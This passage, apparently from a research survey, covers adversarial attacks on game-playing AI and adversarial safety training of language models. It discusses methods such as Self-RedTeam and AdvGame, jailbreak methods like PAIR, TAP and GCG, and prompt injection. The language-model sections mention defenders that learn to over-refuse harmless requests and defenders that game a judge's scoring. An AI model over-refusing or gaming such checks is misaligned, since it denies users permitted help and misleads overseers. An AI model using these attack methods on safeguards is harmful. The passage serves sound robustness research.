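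Training against many opponents can still miss rare attacks. Suppose a training run finds a certain attack only 1% of the time. If 80 opponents train independently, the chance that none of them finds it is $0.99^{80}$, about 45%. The victim may then finish training without facing the attack. A later attacker may be more likely to find it than the original opponents were, because the victim has learned to stop the easier attacks that they learned instead.

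Adding opponents with the same goal is an inefficient way to find uncommon strategies, since most of the opponents will repeat the common ones. Czempin and Gleave suggest training opponents to be as different from each other as possible, which might achieve the same robustness with fewer opponents. Different starting points can also help, as they did when Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack on KataGo.

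Training a population of opponents for Go would take a lot of compute. KataGo's training up to May 2024 took roughly 43,000 GPU-days. If each of 80 opponents trained for as long as KataGo, as Czempin and Gleave's method requires, the total would be about 3.5 million GPU-days. Specialised adversaries would take less compute. If each took 2,223 GPU-days, as the original cyclic adversary did, training 80 from random parameters would take about 178,000 GPU-days, or four times KataGo's training. They would also need further training as the victim improved.

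Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra compute is often acceptable. A developer usually has more compute than an attacker, and training against a population is a useful way to use it once self-play has stopped improving an agent. A developer can also limit how many games outsiders play against the agent. KataGo's developers can't use this defence because anyone can download the program.

None of these experiments tested a superhuman Go program. PATROL uses two policies per player and timescale separation uses one attacker, so both would need far fewer opponents than a population of 80. But timescale separation requires the attacker to keep up with every small change in the victim, and in Go, training a single successful attack has taken hundreds of GPU-days.

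## Victims that keep learning while they are attacked

A test against a frozen copy may overstate the danger to a victim that keeps learning, because the victim may change before an adversary learns to beat it. But such a victim learns partly from games its opponents choose, and some opponents may deliberately choose games that teach it the wrong thing.

### How far an attack carries over

The limit on what a small repair can achieve follows from a theorem by Bui and colleagues about an adversary that trains against a victim other than the one it is meant to beat. Let $S(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)$ be the adversary's discounted reward minus the victim's, and let $A(\pi_\nu)$ again be the highest such score against $\pi_\nu$. The real victim is $\pi_0$, and $\Omega(\varepsilon)$ contains every victim whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi_0$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. The theorem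 is

$$\left|\min_{\pi_\nu\in\Omega(\varepsilon)}A(\pi_\nu)-A(\pi_0)\right|\le C\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is the factor in front of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in the bound on repairs, about 23,000 in the robot example. In words, if the practice victim behaves almost like the real one in every state, the best possible scores against the two are close.

An attacker needs to know something slightly different, namely how a strategy learned on one victim scores against the other. The same reasoning covers this at twice the cost. For any fixed adversary, swapping one victim for the other changes the score by at most $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Let $\alpha$ be the best response to the practice victim $\pi_1$, and $\alpha^*$ the best response to $\pi_0$. Then

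$$S(\alpha,\pi_0)\ge S(\alpha,\pi_1)-C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ge S(\alpha^*,\pi_1)-C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ge S(\alpha^*,\pi_0)-2C\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

An adversary trained on a close copy loses at most $2C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when it plays the real victim. If the victim keeps learning, the possible loss grows with each update and may be 100 times as large after 100 updates of the same size.

Bui and colleagues also say that training against an arbitrary victim can go very badly, though they illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors and don't prove it in general. An adversary that trains against a victim that always plays rock will learn to play paper, which loses every game if the victim switches to scissors.

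The theorem helps little with Go, both because $C$ is so large and because the victim must change only slightly in *every* state. KataGo could fix a weakness while playing almost exactly as before, by learning to rescue a ring at the one move where it used to play elsewhere. Its behaviour in that position would then change completely, and the bound would allow any result.

### Libratus's overnight repairs

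The poker program Libratus fixed weaknesses of this kind during a match. It beat four specialist professionals in January 2017, as Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands, which gave the players time to look for weaknesses.

Before the match, Libratus computed an approximate equilibrium for a simplified game with a limited set of bet sizes. It usually followed this *blueprint* in the first two of the four betting rounds. If an opponent bet an amount that wasn't in the blueprint, Libratus rounded it to a nearby amount that was. Rounding \$101 to \$100 does little harm, but the right reply to \$150 may differ considerably from the right reply to \$100 or \$200.

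From the third round onwards, Libratus computed a new strategy during the hand for the opponent's exact bet instead of rounding the bet. Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit in a small poker game. A program that rounded an unexpected bet could lose 1.465 big blinds per hand to a worst-case opponent, compared with 0.119 for one that recomputed its strategy.

Libratus repaired its first-round strategy at night. It identified the bet sizes the four players had used most that day and measured how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It then chose several and computed equilibrium strategies for the play that followed them. If a computation had converged well enough by morning, Libratus added the result to the blueprint.

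These repairs should have held, because the new strategies were meant to work against any opponent. Libratus used the players' bets only to choose which parts of its strategy to repair. It didn't model their individual styles, so they couldn't undo a repair simply by changing how they played.

Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand. That margin doesn't show how much the nightly updates contributed, since the players never faced a version without them. The method also depends on being able to compute a good response once a weakness is known. KataGo chose losing moves in cyclic positions even with a billion visits, so searching the right position was not enough.

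### The one-on-one Dota bot

OpenAI repaired its first Dota 2 bot, which played a one-on-one version of the game, by retraining it. Professionals tested the bot during a tournament week in August 2017. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), a player called Pajkatt won a game on Monday by buying a magic wand unusually early, which the bot had never seen an opponent do. He baited the bot into a fight and used the wand and other items to recover his health.

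During training, the bots could buy only the item combinations that OpenAI had listed. OpenAI added Pajkatt's combination so that copies of the bot would use it against each other. The bot then won all ten games against one top professional on Wednesday and all six against another on Thursday. These wins test the repair directly only if the players also tried an early wand, and OpenAI made other improvements in the same week.

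Rapid updates also caused trouble. On Wednesday afternoon, the newest bot kept losing health at the start of the game. It had learned to bait other bots into attacking it. Further self-play taught the bot to counter this, but OpenAI didn't wait for that training to finish. It used Monday's bot for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game, and had the combined bot ready only 20 minutes before the next professional arrived.

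OpenAI then let people at the tournament try anything they liked. In over 1,000 games, they found three kinds of exploit. In one, a player lured the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing him around the map while the bot's tower slowly fell. Another used two cheap items to gain a speed advantage and an early kill, and the third required several well-aimed spells at the start. OpenAI wrote that it could fix these much as it had fixed Pajkatt's exploit, but it was already focused on the five-player game and reported no such fix.

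OpenAI (2018) reports that a different repair worked against a test player who had been consistently beating its one-on-one bot. The player began to lose after the developers increased the random variation in the units' health, speed and starting level during the bot's training games. This didn't require anyone to identify the exploit. OpenAI gives no figures for how long the repair took or how long it lasted.

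The bot never became secure against clever play, and OpenAI still described it as exploitable in 2019. Dozens of professionals practised against it in the months after the tournament, so people were adapting to the bot as well.

### OpenAI Five meets the public

OpenAI (2019) let the public play its later program, OpenAI Five, for four days in April, partly to find out how exploitable it was. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and 29 teams won a total of 42. OpenAI Five's reported win rate was 99.4%, or about 99.0% without the 3,140 games that people abandoned.

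According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten of the 42 games the bots lost, and three other teams won three games in a row. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that the bots' learning was switched off, so every team faced the same version and could repeat whatever had worked. OpenAI says the training run ended the day after the event, so training may have continued on a separate copy.

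ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the team with ten wins against OpenAI Five played. The team avoided large fights and attacked buildings in different parts of the map. They intercepted the bots' soldiers to protect their own base and used invisibility to escape ambushes. They also bought items that damage buildings so they could destroy the bots' main structure quickly once it was exposed. The bots were slow to defend it.

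A victim that keeps learning can correct only the behaviour that its training controls. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's technology chief, wrote that the program could learn to deal with invisibility. But other parts of its play, such as the order in which it bought items, followed fixed rules written by people, and he called these a clear weakness that training wouldn't change.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the games against people amounted to 10.7 years of play, which is as much as self-play produced roughly every 12 minutes. If OpenAI had simply added the public games to the training data, the bot would have learned little from its 42 losses because they would have been a tiny part of the data. The developers would have had to give the losses extra weight or create more games like them, as Wu did with cyclic positions.

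OpenAI retired the program from competition afterwards, so it never publicly fixed the weaknesses. Brockman found the result encouraging because nobody had found the kind of easy exploits that hand-written bots suffer from. But the teams had only four days and no trained adversary. Wang and colleagues' adversary played over a hundred times as many games as the teams before it had fully learned to beat KataGo.

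Keeping a victim frozen has another drawback in a game whose rules change. In an online discussion hosted by OpenAI team member nadipity, one of the developers said that OpenAI Five would fall a little further behind with every update to Dota 2. In such a game, a developer has to keep training the victim even if nobody is attacking it.

### Switching between prepared policies

A victim can also adapt without retraining. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) presents PROTECTED, a method that trains a finite set of policies in advance and adjusts how much weight each one gets during use. The training looks for *non-dominated* policies, which usually means that no other policy does at least as well against every attack and better against some. The victim can then switch to a cautious policy under attack without losing much performance when nobody is attacking.

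PROTECTED is designed to keep *regret* low, which is how much more the agent would have earned by using the best single policy in its set from the start. A standard method is to multiply each policy's weight by $e^{\eta u}$ after each game, where $u$ is the payoff that policy would have earned and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $K$ policies, $T$ games, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a suitable $\eta$, the average regret is at most $\sqrt{2\ln K/T}$. For nine policies and 1,000 games, the bound is about 0.07 per game.

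This bound assumes the agent can work out how well every policy would have done. A Go program gets only the result of the policy it used, so it would take longer to find the best policy.

Low regret doesn't guarantee wins, because regret compares the agent only with the policies in its own set. Tseng and colleagues' ninth adversary beat all nine victims from their experiment, even at 4,096 visits. A program that switched between those victims could have almost no regret and still lose most of its games. The approach is more promising if at least one policy in the set already resists the attack.

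### Spotting an attacker

An operator could instead try to stop the attacker from practising. A *stateful* defence keeps a record of earlier games or queries and checks it for patterns that ordinary users rarely produce. The operator might then block the suspicious account, slow it down or retrain the victim on the positions that the account keeps returning to.

Training an adversary should be easy to notice if it all happens on one account. At 100 games a day, the cyclic adversary's million games would take about 27 years. But an attacker with 1,000 accounts, each playing at that rate, could finish in ten days, and each account would look much less suspicious.

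The content of the games is harder to judge. Thousands of innocent Go games share the same opening moves, so a detector would have to compare positions from later in the game. An adversary also loses nearly all its early games, as a beginner would. Its record becomes suspicious only once the attack works and the adversary starts winning, since a novice who beats a superhuman program is almost certainly using an exploit.

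The operator can also reveal less. Tseng and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the victim's network on any position. A Go server could return only the chosen moves, which would prevent the adversary's usual search. An attacker might then train an imitation of the victim on recorded games, as Bui and colleagues did with robots. Practicing against the imitation would help if the imitation copied the victim's mistakes, but ordinary games may contain few of the positions where those mistakes occur.

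### Telling a person what went wrong

Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily tell novices how to stop the cyclic attack. A novice can use this advice without first losing to the attack, and can also apply it to a larger ring or a different group inside the ring.

KataGo has no comparable way to use advice. Its developer has to turn the advice into training positions, and the ones he added didn't correct its mistakes with larger rings. The optional analysis feature from October 2025 is a little closer to learning during use, but a user would have to show KataGo the same danger again in another game.

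How much learning between games helps a victim therefore depends on how broadly it generalizes from its losses. If KataGo learns about only one shape of ring from each loss, an adversary can switch to another. A program that learned as broadly from a loss as a person does from a sentence of advice would be far harder to exploit, even if it updated only once a week.

### Leading the victim astray

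In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a victim always plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's last one. An opponent who knows this can keep playing rock, scissors, paper in that order. After the first rock, the victim plays paper and loses to scissors, then plays rock and loses to paper, then plays scissors and loses to rock. The victim loses every game from the second onwards, even though it learns after each one.

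The danger here comes from learning quickly and predictably. If the victim chooses its moves at random, using the gradual weighting rule from the previous example, no opponent can win more than about 0.015 per game on average over 10,000 games, even if it knows the rule and adapts to it. This follows from the regret bound, because in rock-paper-scissors at least one fixed move always breaks even or better in hindsight.

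No similar guarantee covers a large network that updates on its recent games. The average also doesn't show when the losses occur. An opponent could play normally for 9,999 games and attack only in a single important one.

Sandholm, in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, warns that an agent that models its opponents and exploits their mistakes tends to become exploitable itself. The poker program Libratus mostly avoided this by computing equilibrium strategies. Its human opponents could still influence which bet sizes it analyzed, and might have wasted some of its computing time by making bets they didn't plan to use again. That is a much smaller risk than letting them manipulate the program's model of how they play.

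Brown and Sandholm measured a closely related risk in three smaller poker games. They compared two programs that recomputed their strategy during a hand. One assumed the opponent had been following the blueprint, and the other made sure the new strategy would hold up against any opponent. The table gives each program's exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Game | No recomputing | Assumes the opponent follows the blueprint | Guards against any opponent |
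|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-round hold'em | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Large two-round hold'em | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three-round hold'em | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

The program that relied on an assumption about its opponent did best in the first game but became almost ten times as exploitable in the second. The safer program improved in all three games. Adapting during play can reduce exploitability, but a program that relies on a guess about its opponent can end up much more exploitable than one that doesn't adapt.

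Sandholm describes a way to adapt more freely without this risk. If an opponent has made mistakes in a hand, Libratus can risk up to the amount it gained from them and still do no worse than its blueprint. This requires a reliable estimate of what each mistake was worth, which a Go program that misjudges a ring doesn't have.

An attacker could also damage a learning victim by playing it many times. The victim trained by Tseng and colleagues often became much weaker at ordinary Go when 20% or more of its training data, or about a third of its games, came from play against the adversary. If a victim updated on its public games in the same way, an attacker who supplied that share of the data might weaken it without winning a game.

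A developer can limit the harm by capping the share of data from any one source and keeping old games in the training set. It would also make sense to test each update against past attacks and ordinary opponents before releasing it, and to keep the previous version ready, as OpenAI did in 2017. These checks delay each update, so attackers can exploit each weakness for longer.

### Copying the victim between updates

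Even a victim that learns safely is frozen between updates. If attackers can download or steal a copy, they can practise on it without the operator seeing any of their games. One of Tseng and colleagues' outside adversaries needed only 211 GPU-days of new training to beat the ninth victim at 512 visits. If that training could be split across 100 GPUs with no loss of efficiency, it would take about two days. A victim that updated once a week would be open to the attack for the rest of the week, or longer if the update didn't affect the weakness.

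Slow public updates could even help the attacker, who can use the earlier versions as a curriculum, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo's published networks. Such a curriculum may also partly explain why Tseng and colleagues' ninth adversary, which had followed the victim through every round, did better against deep search than the two outside adversaries.

Testing against a frozen victim seems to overstate the danger when attackers can't copy the victim and the victim repairs itself faster than they learn. Libratus came close to meeting both conditions, since its opponents could study it only by playing against it and it was updated every night. KataGo, which anyone can download, meets neither condition.

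To test a learning victim fairly, researchers would have to let it update on its losses while the adversary trains, and give the adversary a copy of the victim's latest version at fixed intervals. They could then count how many games the victim loses before it stops each attack, and replay old attacks after later updates to see whether any of them work again.

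## Language models trained as attacker and defender

Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, but people can often get an answer by disguising the request. The usual fix resembles the repair loop in Go. Developers train one language model to write disguised requests, train the chatbot on them, and repeat. Researchers call the adversary the *attacker* and the victim the *defender*.

Two recent methods train the attacker and defender at the same time, so neither learns against a frozen opponent. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGame, which uses two separate models.

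### How a conversation differs from a board game

The rules of Go determine who won, but in a conversation another language model, the *judge*, has to decide whether an answer was harmful. Judges disagree, which makes success rates from different papers hard to compare. For example, two groups tested Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that 86.4% of the attacks succeeded, while Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge, found 69.6%.

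A model can also learn to get better scores from the judge without becoming safer. AdvGame's judge normally compares two answers and picks the better one. When Paulus and colleagues had it score each answer separately, the rewards during training looked better, but the trained defender gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 8.5% when the judge compared pairs.

Another difference is that a defender can avoid every harmful answer by refusing every request, so a low attack success rate means little unless the defender still answers harmless requests. Go has no such trivial defence, since a player who always passes will lose. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, the method that Tseng and colleagues suggested for Go, on Llama 3.1 8B. It stopped almost all harmful answers, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered in one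 test fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

The attacker's moves are also open-ended, because it can write any text. But most of these contests consist of one request and one answer, so the attacker doesn't need to plan as far ahead as a Go attacker does to capture a ring of stones.

The defender reads each request before answering, but the same words can come from someone with a harmless purpose or a harmful one. The best answer then depends on how often each kind of person sends them, which the attacker can influence. If the purpose were always clear from the request, the best answer wouldn't depend on the attacker's other choices, and the two sides would have no reason to cycle through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors.

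### Self-RedTeam

Self-RedTeam repeats these steps:

1. Draw a plain request from a collection that is half harmful and half harmless.
2. Have the model rewrite it as the attacker. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent, or a harmless one look suspicious.
3. Have the same model answer as the defender. It sees the rewritten request but not the attacker's reasoning.
4. Have the judge decide whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
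5. Update the model on its rewards in both roles.

Half of the requests skip the rewriting, so the defender also trains on plain ones. Both sides are frozen only while the model generates each batch of conversations.

The core of the game is zero-sum. The defender is scored on whether its answer is harmful and whether it was right to refuse or answer, and the attacker gets the opposite score. If each part is worth one point, the defender earns 2 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, earns 0 for refusing a harmless request, and loses 2 for giving a harmful answer to a harmful request. On an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refuses everything averages 1, while one that refuses only the harmful ones averages 2.

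The full game is not quite zero-sum, because both players also get rewards for following a set format, and the attacker gets another for keeping the intent of the original request. Liu, Jiang and colleagues treat these extra rewards as limits on which strategies the players may use.

A defender at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game is provably safe against every request. In the proof, an unsafe answer scores the defender −1 and a refusal scores at least 0. If some request always drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would always score −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two strategies would not be in equilibrium.

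Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that this guarantees safety only on average. Suppose the defender's average score at equilibrium is 0, and the attacker never sends a certain request. The defender could answer that request harmfully half the time, scoring −1, and helpfully and safely the other half, scoring +1. The attacker would gain nothing by sending it, so this would still be an equilibrium. Wen and colleagues therefore require the defender's answer to be the best one for every possible request, including those the attacker never sends.

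Neither proof shows that training reaches such an equilibrium. Double oracle reaches equilibrium with frozen opponents, so Liu, Jiang and colleagues make too strong a claim when they argue that fixing either side breaks the process needed to reach one.

### AdvGame

Paulus and colleagues object to both main features of Self-RedTeam. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is bound to be unsafe as a defender, so the two roles should not share parameters. They also argue that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker could win just by confusing the defender into replying with gibberish, which is not a useful reply.

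AdvGame is not zero-sum, because the attacker's and defender's goals are not exact opposites. If the original request is harmful, the defender should *deflect* it by replying with safe, related information, and the attacker should get the defender to comply. If the request is harmless, the defender should comply and the attacker should get it to deflect. A gibberish reply from the defender does neither, so it earns the attacker nothing.

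Each round of training works as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a request.
2. The judge discards any version that has changed the request's meaning.
3. The defender writes two answers to each remaining version, and the judge picks the better one.
4. The judge compares the two better answers to decide which version was the stronger attack.
5. The attacker learns to prefer the stronger version, and the defender learns to prefer the better answers.

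Both models learn in every round, so neither is frozen. The requests and answers come from slower-changing copies of the models, whose parameters are moving averages over recent training. Without the averaging, the success rate of the WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model trained without it may overfit to recent changes.

### Attacks adapted to the finished defender

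Most safety tests use prompts written before the defender existed, often to attack other models. A good score on them, like a Go program's win against an old adversary, is weak evidence that the defender can resist an attacker who adapts to it.

Paulus and colleagues therefore also ran attacks that adapt to the finished model. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly revises a request after seeing the defender's replies. TAP does this as a tree search over many revisions. GCG uses the defender's parameters to find a string of text, often unreadable, that makes compliance more likely when added to the request. The last column of the table gives results for AdvGame's own attacker, which had ten attempts at each request. Each figure is the percentage of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded.

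| Base model | Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | original | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

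AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR and TAP, but about the same against GCG. AdvGame's training keeps the attacker's requests close to ordinary language, so the defender never trains on unreadable strings like GCG's. As in Go, the defence is strongest against attacks that resemble those in training.

Part of the Llama defender's safety also came from refusing more often, even when requests were harmless. It complied with 69.9% of harmless requests written to look like attacks, compared with 98.8% for the original model. For Qwen, compliance fell only from 100% to 94.4%.

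The results for Self-RedTeam depend on who ran the attack. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that their method cut PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B by 39%, from 30.5% to 18.5%. The table shows a drop of only 17%. They also tested X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, and its success rate fell only from 88% to 80%.

Stored prompts can make a defender look more secure than it is. LifelongSA, an earlier method, trains two models and freezes each in turn. When Paulus and colleagues tested its published defender on the stored WildJailbreak attacks, only 0.1% succeeded. But *DARWIN* (2026), which presents an attacker that keeps evolving, reports success rates above 92% against the published defenders from both LifelongSA and *MAGIC*. The two tests may have used different requests and judges, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. LifelongSA's defender was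 insecure even though it refused too much, complying with only 11.2% of the harmless requests that looked like attacks.

None of the attacks in the table uses an adversary fully retrained against the finished defender. PAIR, TAP and GCG search for a way around each refusal, but they don't update an attacker's parameters over many games. AdvGame's attacker was trained over many games, but alongside the defender, so its 11.3% score is for an adversary the defender had already faced in training. Training a new attacker against the finished defender would be feasible, since AdvGame trained both models in at most two days on 16 processors.

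### Frozen attackers and learning attackers

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also trained an attacker against a frozen defender. This attacker used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks by Self-RedTeam. This fits the argument from Go that an adversary facing a frozen victim needs only one reliable way to win.

Their test of the defender is less informative. They compared Self-RedTeam with a Qwen2.5-14B defender trained on a fixed set of requests. Stored WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 50.5% against the other defender. But the fixed set apparently contained only plain requests, so Self-RedTeam may have done better because it practised on disguised ones, not because its attacker kept learning.

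In a cleaner comparison, Paulus and colleagues trained one defender against an attacker that learned only to format its requests correctly, not to make them more effective. The table gives the success rates of three sets of stored attacks on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Defender's training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| attacker doesn't improve | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
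| attacker keeps learning | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |

Training against a learning attacker produced a safer defender than training against a fixed one, but the fixed attacker was enough for most of the improvement. On WildJailbreak, it accounts for almost nine tenths of the total reduction. Training against a learning attacker might help more against adaptive attacks, but Paulus and colleagues report this comparison only on stored prompts. Their fixed attacker was also weak, unlike most of the frozen adversaries in Go.

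In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with a trained attacker and froze the two sides in turn. They compared switching sides every ten training steps with switching every step. Stored WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 21.8% of the time with ten-step turns and 22.9% with one-step turns. For DAN attacks, the rates were 22.9% and 28.2%. These are averages over three runs, and the differences are within the variation between runs. Longer turns clearly hurt Balcan and colleagues' classifiers, but ten steps may be too few for a language model to overfit to its opponent.

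The attacker's strength seemed to matter more. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one, the success rate of stored WildJailbreak attacks fell from 31.7% to 21.2%. Some of this drop may come from extra caution, since the defender also complied with fewer harmless requests that looked like attacks (88.8%, down from 95.6%).

Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers also settled on a few ways of framing requests, even though the defender kept learning. A changing opponent is not enough to keep attacks varied. Two techniques for making the attacker's word choices more random didn't solve the problem. The researchers think the attacker may need a direct reward for trying new strategies.

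Training against past opponents is another way to add variety. *CoER* (2026) tests this on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness under adaptive attack, the defender scored 51.7% when neither side trained against past opponents, about 52% or 53% when only one side did, and 54.1% when both did. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the ranking could be due to chance. Training the defender further on example answers raised the score by about 21 points, far more than any choice of opponents did.
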